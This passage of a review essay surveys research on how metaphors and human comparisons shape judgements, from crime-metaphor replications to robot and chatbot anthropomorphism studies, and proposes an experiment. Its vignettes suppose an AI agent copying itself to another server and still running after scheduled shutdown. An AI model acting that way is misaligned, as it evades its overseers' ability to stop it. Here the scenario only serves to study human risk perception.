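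The metaphor also had no detectable effect in experiment 5, although people read it immediately before they chose. Thibodeau and Boroditsky infer that an early metaphor changes how readers interpret what follows. The report said, for example, that the city's "defense systems have weakened", which could describe either a body fighting an infection or a town guarding against a predator. Readers who see the metaphor only in the last sentence have already interpreted that phrase. This explanation is plausible, but it depends on comparing two separate experiments with fewer than 100 people in each group.

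### What people said had influenced them

After proposing a solution, the students in experiment 1 underlined the part of the report they thought had influenced them most. Only 15 of the 485 underlined the metaphor, and most underlined the crime figures. Both groups had read the same figures, so the figures cannot explain why the groups' solutions differed. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that the metaphor's influence was covert.

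But a student who underlined the figures may have been right. Students in both groups may have concluded from the figures that Addison had to do something drastic, while the metaphor affected what some of them thought it should do. Each student had read only one version and could not check what they would have written after reading the other. The question was also about the most influential part, so a student who noticed a slight effect of the metaphor had no reason to underline it.

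A gap of 18 percentage points could arise if 18 students in every 100 would have answered differently after reading the other version, while the other 82 would have given the same answer. Those 82 would have been right not to underline the metaphor. But removing the 15 students who named the metaphor left the effect essentially unchanged, so some of the students it swayed must have underlined something else.

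The answers to this question were also a poor guide to how much the metaphor mattered. In experiment 5, 10% of people named the metaphor as the strongest influence, though it had no detectable effect on the group. In experiment 1, where the effect was large, only 3% did. Some of the 10% may have been right about themselves, but people evidently can both miss a metaphor's influence and report one that researchers don't detect.

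### Remembering the word

Two years later, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013) raised another objection to their own question in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*. Participants might have known the metaphor influenced them but cited statistics to look rational. The researchers therefore tested whether people remembered the metaphor at all.

Researchers first checked that people could see what the metaphors implied. They told 226 participants that one official called crime a beast and another called it a virus, and asked which policy each probably supported. Participants matched the official who said "beast" with an enforcement policy 87% of the time, and the official who said "virus" with an enforcement policy 40% of the time. People can therefore work out the implications when they see both metaphors together.

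In three further experiments, 939 people read the one-word version and then chose the best policy from a list of four or five. Enforcement was chosen by 42% of those who read about a beast and 31% of those who read about a virus. Since people could compare the alternatives, the metaphor did more than determine which idea came to mind first. The 11-point gap was smaller than the 17-point gap in the earlier one-word experiment, where people had to think of their own solutions.

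Two of these experiments ended with a memory test, in which participants filled in the missing word in "Crime is a _____ ravaging the city of Addison". Only 47% remembered the metaphor, even though the researchers accepted related words such as "plague" or "predator". Among people who remembered it, 54% had chosen a policy that matched the metaphor, compared with 56% of those who had forgotten it. Thibodeau and Boroditsky concluded that a metaphor can influence people who don't explicitly remember it.

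The comparison between people who remembered the metaphor and those who forgot it is too imprecise to show whether the metaphor affected both groups. About half the answers would match the metaphor by chance if it had no effect, so its overall effect is roughly five points. With 524 people, the difference between the two groups has a margin of error of nearly nine points either way.

The test measures whether people remember the word afterwards, so their awareness during reading could be higher or lower than the results suggest. Someone might read "virus", consciously decide that the city should look for the source of the problem, and a few minutes later remember the decision but not the word. Another person might remember the word without suspecting that it had affected their choice.

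### Four experiments that found no effect

Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, suspected that the earlier designs allowed other explanations of the results. They added a third version of the report, which called crime "a problem", to compare each metaphor with a more neutral description. They also wrote versions without the phrases that might reinforce the metaphor, saying, for example, that Addison was "secure" five years ago instead of "in good shape".

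In their first two experiments, one in the Netherlands and one in the United States, participants ranked five policies both before and after reading. The researchers scored each person from 0 to 2 by counting the enforcement policies among their top two choices. Reading the report raised the average score from 1.16 to 1.44 among the Dutch and from 0.75 to 1.15 among the Americans. The increase did not detectably depend on whether the report mentioned a beast, a virus or a problem.

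The researchers worried that ranking the policies in advance might have affected the second ranking, so they dropped that step from the third experiment. They still found no effect of the metaphor. Each of these experiments had only about 250 people, too few to detect a small effect reliably, so the researchers repeated the third one with 1,026. The average scores were 1.05 for the beast, 1.09 for the virus and 1.10 for the problem. Removing the reinforcing phrases made no difference, nor did counting only each person's first choice.

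If the metaphor had no effect, there was no influence for anyone to miss. The people who said the crime figures had persuaded them may have been right, since reading about rising crime did make participants in the first two experiments favour enforcement more. Steen and colleagues did not go that far, suggesting instead that metaphors may work only under certain conditions, such as when readers need help to understand an unfamiliar subject. They also doubted that remembering a word afterwards is a good measure of its effect during reading.

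### A dispute about neighbourhood watch

In their reply, *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) focused on one of the five policies, which was to develop neighbourhood watch programmes and do more community outreach. They argued that the public's understanding of this policy had changed. On a scale from 0 (entirely reform) to 100 (entirely enforcement), 35 raters placed it at 59 in 2011, while 242 new raters placed it at 37 in 2014. Ratings of the other four policies barely changed. Steen and colleagues had followed the older ratings and counted neighbourhood watch as enforcement.

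Thibodeau and Boroditsky combined their own new experiment with the part of Steen and colleagues' largest experiment that used the original beast and virus reports, for a total of 876 people. When they counted neighbourhood watch as reform, 34.0% of beast readers and 29.6% of virus readers preferred enforcement. When they counted it as enforcement, virus readers appeared keener on enforcement than beast readers. The direction of the result therefore depends on how researchers classify one answer, though the new ratings are a good reason to prefer the first method.

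The evidence for the smaller effect is also fragile. A gap of 4.4 points between groups of this size could easily occur by chance (p is about 0.16 in a simple comparison). The researchers reported p = 0.041 from a statistical model that adjusted for characteristics such as age and politics and allowed the metaphor's effect to differ between men and women. In such a model, this p-value applies only to women, and the estimated effect for men is almost zero.

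Comparing all five policies separately, rather than sorting them into two types, gave stronger evidence that the metaphor changed people's choices (p = 0.003). Most of the difference came from neighbourhood watch, which was the first choice of 32% of people who read the virus metaphor and 20% of those who read the beast metaphor. But the beast group chose economic programmes somewhat more often than the virus group did, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. A metaphor may therefore affect people's answers without leading them to the conclusion it seems to imply.

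To avoid the ambiguous policy, Thibodeau and Boroditsky gave another 521 people a choice between more street patrols and better education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of those who read the beast metaphor and 53.4% of those who read the virus metaphor. The researchers tested whether more than half of all answers matched the metaphor (p = 0.039). Comparing the two groups directly, using the published percentages, gives a p-value of about 0.08.

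Thibodeau and Boroditsky also disputed that "crime is a problem" was neutral. In a separate survey, people rated how severe each description made crime sound, giving "problem" 58 out of 100, compared with 80 for "beast" and 78 for "virus". The wording that replaces a metaphor may therefore have effects of its own. This is a fair objection to using "problem" as a baseline, but it doesn't explain why Steen and colleagues found no difference between the beast and the virus.

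Both sides' data are consistent with a real effect, though probably a much smaller one than the first experiments suggested. In 2011, the metaphor appeared to matter more than whether someone was a Republican or a Democrat. In the 2015 experiments, Republicans were 10 to 20 points more likely than others to favour enforcement, while the metaphor changed support by about 5 to 7 points.

### Later tests

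Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, repeated the first experiment with 115 German students and graduates. They reported a successful replication, with beast readers more likely to propose enforcement (p = 0.034). But they used a one-tailed test, which counts only differences in the predicted direction and so halves the p-value, and they left out 30 people whose proposals mixed the two approaches equally. When they included these people, as the original researchers had, the difference was no longer significant. Six participants named the figure of speech as the strongest influence, and excluding them again changed little.

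The entry for *Metaphors We Think With* in FORRT's online catalogue of replications lists this as the only replication of the 2011 paper and marks it as successful. That verdict is based on the abstract, which does not mention the one-tailed test or the missing answers.

A meta-analysis of 91 experiments on political metaphor, with 34,783 participants, compared metaphorical descriptions with non-metaphorical ones. It therefore excluded the 2011 crime experiments but included those by Steen and colleagues. Changing individual words had an average effect of d = 0.04. If opinion were evenly split, this would change the answers of one or two people in every hundred. Descriptions that recast a whole issue, such as presenting an election as a strategic contest, had a larger average effect (d = 0.22), perhaps because they change more of the content.

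On average, individual metaphorical words hardly affected attitudes, such as which policy people preferred (d = 0.03), but had a larger effect on beliefs, such as who was to blame or how serious a threat was (d = 0.27). The estimate for beliefs comes from only 16 studies and has a wide plausible range, from 0.06 to 0.48. Larger effects were also somewhat more common in small studies, possibly because small studies that found no effect were not published.

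### What would have to be true of AI

In the 2026 experiment with 815 readers, researchers found little sign that metaphors influenced judgements about AI. They also did not ask readers what had influenced them, so the experiment offers little evidence about whether people notice such an influence.

If Thibodeau and Boroditsky are right about how metaphors work, a metaphor should influence readers most when the rest of the text is open to interpretation. Suppose an incident report says that an AI agent copied its files to another server. This sounds like an attempt to get away if the report opens by saying the agent "wanted to escape", but like a misplaced backup if it opens by describing a "configuration fault". The opening would have less influence if the report explained who had set up the copying. The same reasoning suggests that a human comparison in the headline will matter more than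 one in the final paragraph.

People also take comparisons between AI and humans more literally than the crime metaphors. Nobody thinks that crime has teeth, but some readers will believe that an agent that "retaliated" was angry. They could readily cite that anger as a reason to expect another attack, so in one sense they would be aware of the human comparison. But they might not notice that they inferred the anger only from the verb. If researchers asked them to underline the most influential passage, they might choose the sentence containing "retaliated". The researchers would then record that these readers had noticed the wording, when they had only accepted what it said.

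The crime experiments provide even less evidence about readers who already think of chatbots as people, because the text they read may contain no metaphor for them to underline or forget.

Researchers could test whether people notice the influence of wording about AI by giving each person one of two descriptions of an incident and asking for an estimate of the risk. They could then show everyone both descriptions and ask how much the wording had changed their estimate. Comparing these answers with the actual difference between the two groups' estimates would show whether people underestimate the influence of wording on average. Asking some participants to think aloud as they read might also capture thoughts they would later forget, although it could make them read more carefully than usual.

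Researchers could also warn half the participants beforehand that the description might be misleading. If the warning reduced the effect, that would suggest people can correct for the wording once they know to look for it. If it made no difference, participants might be unable to detect the influence even when warned, or they might have noticed the human comparison, thought about it and decided it was right. This test would not settle whether people make the comparison before they have had time to reflect, which is a separate question raised by dual-process accounts of thinking, because an influence can go unnoticed without being quick or automatic.

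## Quick and considered judgements that a machine is like a person

People will be polite to a computer and then deny that they think of it as a person. In 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues asked people to rate a computer's performance. People gave higher ratings when they entered them on that same computer than when they used a different one. Nass's team concluded that people were following the rules of politeness, like a dinner guest who praises the food more warmly to the cook than to a friend. Nass and Byron Reeves later argued in a book that people treat computers and television like real people and places, an idea they called the Media Equation.

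In 2000, Nass and Youngme Moon argued that people who respond to a computer as if it were human are not anthropomorphising it, because they know that it isn't human. Their participants, experienced adult computer users, said afterwards that they did not attribute human characteristics to the machine. In *Model of dual anthropomorphism* (2018), Zlotowski, Sumioka and colleagues suggest other explanations for such denials. People may be embarrassed to admit that a computer seems human to them, or they may see it that way without being aware of it.

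Some researchers distinguish mindless from mindful anthropomorphism. *What Does It Mean to Anthropomorphize Robots?* (Bhatti and Robert, 2023) describes the mindless kind as an effortless reaction to a familiar cue, such as a voice, and the mindful kind as a conscious decision to use what one knows about people to understand something unfamiliar. Thanking a chatbot out of habit is probably mindless, while a researcher who argues that a model trained on human writing may deceive people as humans do is making a mindful comparison. Slowing down might be enough to correct a mistaken mindless comparison, but a mistaken mindful one calls for a counterargument.

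Bhatti and Robert struggled to find robot studies that show when people make quick judgements and when they make considered ones. They also cite research in which people found it hard work to keep treating a robot as human-like and gave up over time, which suggests that the human comparison is not always effortless.

### A quiz game with a robot

Zlotowski and colleagues tried to separate quick judgements from considered ones using dual-process theory. In this theory, Type 1 thinking does not need working memory (the capacity to hold information in mind while using it) and is typically fast and unconscious, while Type 2 thinking does need it and is typically slow and deliberate. They predicted that a robot's emotional behaviour would affect both what people said about it and less direct measures, but that giving people a reason to think carefully would affect only what they said.

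Forty Japanese undergraduates hosted a version of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, with a robot called Robovie R2 as the contestant. Each student read out five clues about national animals. An assistant in the next room controlled the robot, which always got three answers right and two wrong. For half the students, it raised its hands and said "Yippee" after a right answer, and lowered its head and said "Ohh" after a wrong one. For the others, it said "I understand" in Japanese and moved its hands at random.

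The robot then asked the student to rate its performance from 1 to 100. Since the robot performed identically every time, the researchers took a higher rating as a sign that the student was treating it more like a person. After the game, they told half the students that they would have to explain their answers to the remaining tasks, to encourage careful thought, and told the other half that their answers would be anonymous.

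The students then did a priming task. A picture of a robot appeared for a tenth of a second, followed by the silhouette of a person or an object, and they had half a second to say which it was. If they associated the robot with people, seeing it should have helped them recognise the human silhouettes. They filled in the questionnaires about the robot last.

| Measure | Emotional against unemotional robot | Careful thought against anonymity |
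|---|---|---|
| Direct: traits such as "sociable" (1 to 7) | 3.70 against 3.11 (p = 0.03) | No detectable effect |
| Direct: human-likeness, such as "inanimate" or "living" (1 to 5) | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |
| Indirect: performance rating (1 to 100) | 72.6 against 63.9 (p = 0.02) | No detectable effect |
| Indirect: recognising human silhouettes after seeing the robot | No detectable effect | No detectable effect |

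The robot's emotions affected one direct and one indirect measure. The instruction to expect questions had no effect on any measure, and it could not have changed the performance ratings because students had already given them. The researchers had also predicted that students who treated the robot more socially would associate it more with people in the priming task, but the two measures were unrelated.

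Among students who expected anonymity, those who gave the robot more human traits also rated its performance higher (p = 0.04). Among those who expected to explain themselves, there was no such relationship (p = 0.95). Zlotowski and colleagues had not predicted this difference, but they built their "dual" model on it. In this model, people form a quick impression of a robot as human-like, which drives how they treat it. They report that impression on a questionnaire unless they have the motivation and capacity to replace it with a considered answer.

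The model would explain why Nass and Moon's participants denied what their behaviour suggested, since an experimenter's direct question would make them think. But the evidence for it is weak. Each of the two groups had only 20 students, and a significant correlation in one group and a non-significant one in the other do not show that the groups differ. Comparing the two correlations using the published figures gives a p-value of about 0.13. The performance rating is also a doubtful measure of politeness, because students may have enjoyed the livelier robot more. Nass's team compared ratings given to the same computer with ratings given elsewhere, but in this study every student gave their rating to the robot itself.

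### Sorting robots, people and weapons

The implicit association test infers what people associate with each other from how fast they sort pictures or words. MacDorman, Vasudevan and Ho (2008), in *Does Japan really have robot mania?*, used one to study whether people link robots with danger. University staff in the United States and Japan saw silhouettes on a screen and sorted them with two keys. The test had five blocks:

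1. Sort robots from humans.
2. Sort weapons from harmless objects.
3. Do both at once, with robots and weapons sharing one key, and humans and harmless objects sharing the other.
4. Sort robots from humans again, with the keys swapped.
5. Do both at once with the new keys, so that robots now share a key with harmless objects.

Half the participants met the two pairings in the opposite order. Someone who associates robots with weapons should find the third block easier than the fifth. The score is roughly

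D = (average time when robots share a key with harmless objects − average time when they share one with weapons) / standard deviation of the times

For example, if the averages were 910 and 850 milliseconds and the standard deviation was 300, D would be 0.20. These times are invented, but the average score in the study was 0.20, so participants associated weapons more with robots than with people. Yet when asked in the questionnaire which was more threatening, both the Americans and the Japanese on average chose people.

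MacDorman and colleagues read the score as a sign that participants felt somewhat threatened by robots, but their own account of the method suggests a more cautious reading. They point out that an association is not a belief and that people can pick one up from their culture without sharing the attitude behind it. Someone who has seen *The Terminator* may associate robots with guns and still reasonably think that people are more dangerous than the robots of 2008.

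*Dissociation between Users' Explicit and Implicit Attitudes towards Artificial Intelligence* (Fietta, Zecchinato and colleagues, 2022) later covered AI more broadly. The researchers had 829 people sort pleasant and unpleasant words along with pictures of humans and machines doing the same jobs, such as a delivery boy and a delivery drone. The scores favoured humans for 77% of people and AI for 6%. However, when asked for their opinion of AI, 70% said it was positive. The two measures did not match for 87% of people, which the researchers attributed to unconscious bias.

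The sorting task compares AI with humans, while the question was about AI alone, so someone who likes AI but likes people more would give answers that seem to conflict. Fietta and colleagues acknowledge that the measures should have been more alike. The 87% is also less striking than it sounds, because most people scored in favour of humans and most said they liked AI. About 87% would have given mismatched answers even if the two measures were unrelated. Based on the published counts, about 75% of those who said they liked AI had scores favouring humans, compared with about 82% of everyone else. The test therefore does very little to predict what a given person will say about AI.

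Both tests set machines against humans, but neither measures whether people see a machine as a person, since someone could prefer humans precisely because machines seem so unlike them. A test of mind perception comes closer to measuring this. In *Real-World Implicit Association Task for Studying Mind Perception*, Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024) had 55 people watch through a transparent screen as a robot called Pepper and a human actor performed the same actions, such as waving or pretending to drive. After each action, the screen turned opaque and participants clicked to say whether the action required a high or low capacity for agency (doing) or experience (feeling).

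Participants chose "high experience" less often for the robot than for the human. They also took longer to judge the robot's experience and moved the mouse less directly to their answer, which the researchers interpreted as hesitation. They chose "high agency" more often for the robot, perhaps because it exceeded their low expectations. But these 55 people were part of a group of 160, and Pekçetin, Evsen and colleagues (2024), in *Mind Perception at Play*, found no detectable difference in agency choices across the whole group. People still took longer to judge the robot's agency than the human's. Only the timing and mouse movements are implicit measures here, because choosing "high" or "low" is a considered answer to a question about minds, and participants had up to 30 seconds to give it.

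### How far the two kinds of measure agree

Implicit and explicit measures sometimes agree on the broad pattern. Research reviewed in *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars* (2025) found that people answering questionnaires credit AI systems with less experience than agency, and Pekçetin's participants were likewise reluctant to credit a robot with feeling. But the measures often disagree about which people or groups differ. In *A Cross-Cultural Comparison on Implicit and Explicit Attitudes Towards Artificial Agents*, Japanese participants reported more positive attitudes towards robots than Dutch participants did, but the two groups' scores on an implicit association test did not show this difference.

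*Mind Perception Influences Perceived AI Companionability* (2026) reviews evidence that most implicit signs of seeing a mind in a robot do not match what people say about its mind, though implicit signs of attributing feelings to it do. People may see minds in machines while interacting with them and sincerely deny it afterwards, which would fit the Media Equation experiments. Alternatively, the implicit measures may be poor. In the quiz study, students who did better at recognising human silhouettes after seeing the robot tended, if anything, to describe it as less human. The correlations were weak, and Zlotowski and colleagues questioned whether their task measured anthropomorphism at all. They knew of no validated indirect measure to check it against.

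Quick and considered judgements can also differ on subjects other than machines. MacDorman and colleagues report that when psychologists introduced the implicit association test in 1998, its correlations with answers to direct questions ranged from 0.04 to 0.64, and only two of 16 were statistically significant. Early users claimed that the test revealed attitudes stored in memory. Critics replied that people may construct a response on the spot, and that nothing in the procedure ensures that they are unaware of the attitude. A fast response is therefore not necessarily unconscious or closer to what a person really believes.

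### Did the robot break the vase on purpose?

Making people hurry is a more direct way to study quick judgements. In 2008, the psychologist Evelyn Rosset gave participants 2.4 seconds to say whether someone had done something on purpose or by accident. Participants judged ambiguous acts to be intentional more often than people without a time limit did. Rosset concluded that people assume intention by default and need time to override the assumption.

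*Intentionality Attribution to Social Robots* (Zerka, 2023) adapted this test for robots. In the first study, people in Poland saw a picture of either a human-like robot, a mechanical robot or a man called Robert, and then judged 22 acts. The second study used only the robots. The table gives the percentage of "on purpose" answers without a time limit and with a limit of 2.4 seconds.

| Type of act | Example | Study 1: no limit, limit | Study 2: no limit, limit |
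|---|---|---|---|
| Clearly accidental | Fell down the stairs | 9%, 22% | 10%, 21% |
| Usually accidental | Broke the vase | 25%, 36% | 24%, 35% |
| Usually intentional | Deleted the email | 69%, 52% | 53%, 45% |
| Clearly intentional | Baked a cake | 86%, 68% | 79%, 66% |

Under time pressure, people more often thought that accidents were intentional, as Rosset's theory predicts. But they less often thought that intentional acts were intentional, which the theory does not predict. Zerka considers several explanations, including the wording of the sentences and the danger of missing a hostile act. A simpler possibility is that people in a hurry sometimes guess. If four in ten of the hurried answers in the first study had been random guesses, the percentages in the table would have been 25, 35, 61 and 71. These are close to the observed percentages, except for the acts that are usually intentional.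 Zerka checked that hurried answers about the ambiguous acts differed from 50%, so people were not guessing on every question, but they could still have guessed on many.

People judged the robots' accidents to be intentional more often than Robert's, whether or not they had a time limit. If this came from a quick comparison with humans, people should have given this answer more often for the human-like robot than for the mechanical one, but they did not. Zerka suggests that people think of robots as machines that don't make mistakes, so they assume a robot that breaks a vase was programmed to do it. In that case, "on purpose" reflects mechanomorphism, the view of the robot as a machine, rather than a human analogy. A researcher who counts these answers without asking what people mean by them could mistake one for the other.

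### An experiment on AI danger

None of these studies asked hurried or distracted people to judge how dangerous an AI system was. MacDorman's weapons test comes closest, but it measures an association with robots in general. The following design would apply the same methods to a judgement of risk.

Every participant reads the same report about an AI agent that was assigned to tidy a company's files, copied its own program to a second server, and was still running after its scheduled shutdown. Each participant also reads one of three comparisons, which liken the agent to a night guard still in the building after a shift, a dog still in the garden after dark, or a sprinkler still running after the rain has started. Half the participants have to remember a string of eight letters while they read and answer, which occupies working memory without making them answer before they finish reading.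 Separately, half are warned beforehand that the report contains a comparison that may mislead them. Combining these conditions gives twelve groups.

Participants then give three ratings from 0 to 100:

- **Capability:** could the agent get past the company's security?
- **Intention:** did it copy itself in order to avoid being shut down?
- **Danger:** how likely is it to cause serious damage within a month?

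Finally, they estimate how many points the comparison added to or subtracted from each rating. This lets people who noticed only a small effect report it, which they could not do in the crime experiments.

The table shows how much higher the danger rating might be with the guard than with the sprinkler. All the numbers are invented.

| Condition | Quick, unnoticed effect | Considered inference |
|---|---|---|
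| No load, no warning | 10 points | 10 points |
| Load, no warning | 20 points | 2 points |
| No load, warning | 2 points | 10 points |
| Load and warning | 18 points | 2 points |
| Participants' own estimate (no load, no warning) | 1 point | 9 points |

An ordinary vignette experiment, without load or a warning, would find a difference of 10 points in both cases. If the comparison works quickly, load should increase its effect, because people have less capacity to correct their first impression. A warning should help mainly when they have that capacity to spare. People can be well aware of a quick reaction, so only the estimate of 1 point would show that the effect went unnoticed.

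If people instead reason from the guard to the danger, cognitive load should interfere with that reasoning and reduce the effect. A warning should make little difference, because they have already thought about the comparison and judged it a good one.

A 10-point difference in every condition would be harder to interpret. It could mean that people make the comparison quickly and still agree with it on reflection, or that they cannot correct for it even when they try. If warned participants rated the guard version as less dangerous than the sprinkler version, that would probably mean they had overcorrected.

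Guessing would be less of a problem here than in Zerka's studies, at least for detecting a quick effect. People who guess give the same answers on average whichever comparison they read, so guessing shrinks the difference between the groups and could not raise it from 10 points to 20. But it could cut the difference from 10 points to 2, which would make a quick effect look like a considered inference. Participants should therefore also answer factual questions about the report. If load makes them fail those, a smaller difference is weak evidence about how they reasoned.

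Comparing the agent to a dog would help show whether only a human comparison raises intention ratings. If the dog raised them as much as the guard did, people might be responding to the idea of a living creature that wants things. If only the guard raised them, the effect would depend on something more specific to people, such as making plans or having reasons to disobey. Separate ratings of intention and danger matter for the same reason as in the experiments on autonomy and intelligence. For example, the guard might raise intention by 15 points and danger by only 3 if readers thought the agent wanted to stay on but was too incompetent to do much harm.

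The experiment would need far more people than most of the studies above. If individual ratings had a standard deviation of 25 points, reliably detecting an increase from 10 to 20 points under load would take about 200 people per group, or 2,400 in all. Zlotowski and colleagues had ten per group. Showing that the warning works less well under load, as in the invented figures, would take more than 1,000 per group.

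Even then, comparing the guard and sprinkler groups could miss an unstated analogy that participants bring with them. If people have a quick habit of picturing an AI agent as a person, which they normally correct, cognitive load should raise the intention ratings even in the sprinkler group. Guessing pulls answers towards the middle of the scale, so it could explain a rise from 30 to 40 but not one from 60 to 70. The researchers would therefore need a report that most people already read as a sign of intention when they are not under load.

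## What surveys and studies of users show

Most people have some picture of AI before a researcher gives them anything to read. Surveys can show what that picture is, and whether people who think of AI in human terms trust it more or fear it more.

### Completing the sentence "AI is like"

For *From tools to thieves*, researchers at Stanford University and the coaching company BetterUp asked 12,933 Americans to give the best metaphor for how AI works by completing the sentence "AI is like ___ because ___". About 1,000 new people took part in each of 12 months between May 2023 and August 2024. The researchers disabled copying and pasting, and dropped 276 answers that looked too much like ChatGPT's.

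To sort the answers, the researchers used a language model to turn each one into a list of numbers, so that answers with similar meanings had similar numbers. A clustering program then put about 80% of the answers into 50 clusters, which the researchers merged by hand into 20 groups. For example, they combined a cluster about stringing ideas together with one about a chef mixing ingredients. They then added leftover answers that were close enough to one of the groups, but about a tenth did not fit any group.

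The largest groups compared AI to a tool (10%), a brain (10%) and a search engine (9%), followed by an assistant and a robot (8% each). Smaller groups compared it to a teacher (3%), a friend (2%) or a god (1%), and only 57 people called it a thief.

Metaphors may reveal something that direct questions miss. People who are asked whether AI has feelings can tell what the researcher is interested in and have a chance to correct their first impression. Nass and Moon's participants denied that they thought of computers as human, although they behaved as if they did. When asked for a metaphor, people choose their own terms and don't know that anyone will score their answer for human-likeness. Someone might deny that AI has feelings and still write, as one participant did, that it is like a child that "is happy to provide output and is proud of it".

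But people also have to compare AI with something to answer the question, and anyone who wants to say that AI answers questions will soon think of a teacher or a librarian. A participant who likened AI to a professor "because it always has the answer" was describing what it can do, and may not expect it to have a professor's ambitions. A metaphor shows that a comparison came to mind, but not that the person uses it to judge risks.

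### A score made from pronouns

The researchers measured human-likeness with a language model that fills in missing words. For the metaphor "AI is a teacher", the model estimates how probable "he" or "she" would be in place of "AI", compared with "it":

A = log [(P(he) + P(she)) / P(it)]

They counted a metaphor as human-like if A was above zero. To measure warmth, they took words that earlier research had linked to being warm or cold, and used the difference between the two sets' average numbers to define a direction. They scored each metaphor from −1 to 1 by how closely its numbers pointed in that direction. They scored competence the same way.

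Pronouns are a rough guide to how human-like people think AI is. Comparisons with animals scored as more human-like on average than comparisons with a brain, probably because people call their pets "he" and "she", although some people in the brain group credited AI with human-level thinking. The warmth score has a similar problem. One participant wrote that AI is like a dog, which can be gentle and loving, but "you don't know if it may suddenly bite". This counted as a warm metaphor, even though the warning in it matters for research on risk.

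In relative terms, the share of human-like metaphors rose by 34% over the study and average warmth rose by 41%, while average competence fell by 8%. Human-like metaphors were still a minority, at very roughly a quarter of the total. Average warmth stayed near 0.1 on a scale from −1 to 1, so the 41% increase was only a few hundredths of a point.

The groups are better evidence of a real change because they do not depend on the pronoun score. Comparisons to teachers, friends and assistants became more common, while comparisons to computers and search engines became rarer. However, different people answered each month, so nobody knows how many individuals changed their minds. The chatbots were also changing, so some people may have been accurately describing new products rather than seeing the old ones differently.

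### What the metaphors predict

Participants also answered questions about how much they trusted AI and how willing they were to use it. The table shows how much of the variation between people the researchers could explain as they added more information.

| Information used | Trust | Willingness to adopt |
|---|---|---|
| Date, demographics and use of AI tools | 12% | 10% |
| The above and the 20 metaphor groups | 15% | 13% |
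| All of the above and the scores for human-likeness, warmth and competence | 21% | 18% |

The paper's abstract attributes the full 21% and 18% to the metaphors and their scores, but more than half of each figure came from who the participants were, when they answered and how much they used AI. The metaphors and scores added 9 and 8 percentage points, which is still a fair amount for a single sentence.

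Warmth and competence predicted trust much better than human-likeness did. People who called AI a thief trusted it less, even though a thief is as human as a friend. Demographic differences also suggest that human-likeness has no fixed relationship with trust. Women gave more human-like metaphors than men and trusted AI less, while older and non-white participants gave more human-like metaphors and trusted it more. However, all participants wrote their metaphor before rating AI, and writing a negative one such as "thief" might have lowered the rating.

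Trust in AI and willingness to adopt it don't measure how dangerous people think it is, because someone may use a chatbot every day and still think that AI could do great harm.

### Mind and threat

The Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience survey includes direct questions about threat. The Sentience Institute, a research organisation, has run it in the United States since 2021. *2025 End of Year Summary* (Pauketat, 2026) mentions a wave collected in 2025, but the newest published results are from November and December 2024. *Prolific Data May Misestimate Some AI Attitudes* (Pauketat, Ladak and Anthis, 2026) reports those results and compares two samples, one of 1,099 people from a nationally representative panel and one of 1,510 from Prolific.

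| Measure | National panel | Prolific |
|---|---|---|
| Mind perception (0 to 100) | 45.6 | 40.6 |
| Perceived threat (1 to 7) | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| Support a ban on developing sentient AI | 66% | 57% |
| Believe that sentient AI already exists | 17% | 11% |
| Have had a conversation with a robot or AI | 29% | 64% |

National support for a ban had been 58% in 2021 and 62% in 2023. These percentages leave out people with no opinion. They are also an imperfect measure of fear, because a person might oppose creating sentient AI out of concern that it would suffer. The researchers group the questions about bans with those about moral consideration.

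Much of the research on this subject relies on Prolific, so the differences between the samples matter. Participants in the metaphor study matched the US population on gender, ethnicity, education and age. But such matching may not be enough, because differences in age, sex, income, politics and experience with AI did not reliably account for the gaps between the two 2024 samples. Prolific studies probably understate how much Americans attribute a mind to AI and how threatened they feel by it.

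Questions about AI in general also hide large differences between systems. In *Robots, Chatbots, Self-Driving Cars*, 975 Americans on Prolific rated 14 AI systems and 12 other things, from a plate to an adult human, on four qualities. Each participant saw 13 of the 26, with a picture and a two-sentence description, and answered two questions per quality on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Quality | Lowest-rated AI | Highest-rated AI | Lowest and highest overall |
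|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning, self-control | Jennie, a robot puppy (22) | Cicero, which plays the game Diplomacy (39) | Rock (4), adult human (94) |
| Experience: pleasure, pain | Roomba, a vacuum cleaner (5) | Jennie (17) | Plate (4), adult human (97) |
| Moral agency: doing wrong, being responsible | Roomba (23) | Tesla's Full Self-Driving car (55) | Plate (9), adult human (94) |
| Moral patiency: being wronged | Roomba (18) | Jennie (36) | Rock (12), adult human (95) |

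Participants attributed different human qualities to different machines. They rated the robot puppy lowest of the AIs in agency and highest in experience. They rated ChatGPT's capacity for pleasure and pain about the same as a rock's. Cicero scored highest for agency and was described as using deceptive strategies, yet participants held the car more responsible for harm. They may have been thinking of what a car can do to a pedestrian rather than of what goes on inside it.

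All 14 systems scored below 40 for agency and below 17 for experience, while Prolific participants in the 2024 survey gave AI in general an average of 40.6 for mind. The questions differed, so the numbers are not directly comparable. Still, the word "AI" may make people think of something more human-like than the products they use.

### A financial adviser called David

Research on products addresses the narrower question of whether a human-like system makes people feel safer using it. Reani, He and Bao tested this in *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception* (2026) with 1,256 people, nearly all American. Participants asked a chatbot how to invest their savings, and it recommended an investment. They then rated, on seven-point scales, how human-like the chatbot seemed, how much they trusted it and how risky it would be to follow its advice.

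The researchers randomly varied the chatbot's picture (a person's photo or a picture of a computer), name (David or a bot with a number), and writing style (friendly or procedural). Friendly writing raised perceived human-likeness by 0.29 points and the person's photo raised it by 0.20, while the name made no difference. The eight versions explained only 1.6% of the variation in how human-like the chatbot seemed, and they had no detectable effect on trust.

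The paper's main conclusions therefore rest on differences between people that the researchers did not control. Some participants saw the chatbot as more human-like than others did, whichever version they used. These people trusted its competence more, and people who trusted its competence saw less risk. But people who saw it as more human-like also saw more risk for reasons that this kind of trust does not explain. The two paths add up as follows, per point of perceived human-likeness:

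total = direct path + (human-likeness to trust × trust to risk)

0.084 = 0.154 + 0.218 × (−0.320)

Overall, people who found the chatbot more human-like thought its advice slightly riskier. According to the abstract, human-likeness indirectly lowers perceived risk through both trust in the chatbot's competence and emotional trust. The results for trust in competence fit that description, but emotional trust was associated with slightly higher perceived risk, or with no detectable difference, depending on the statistical model.

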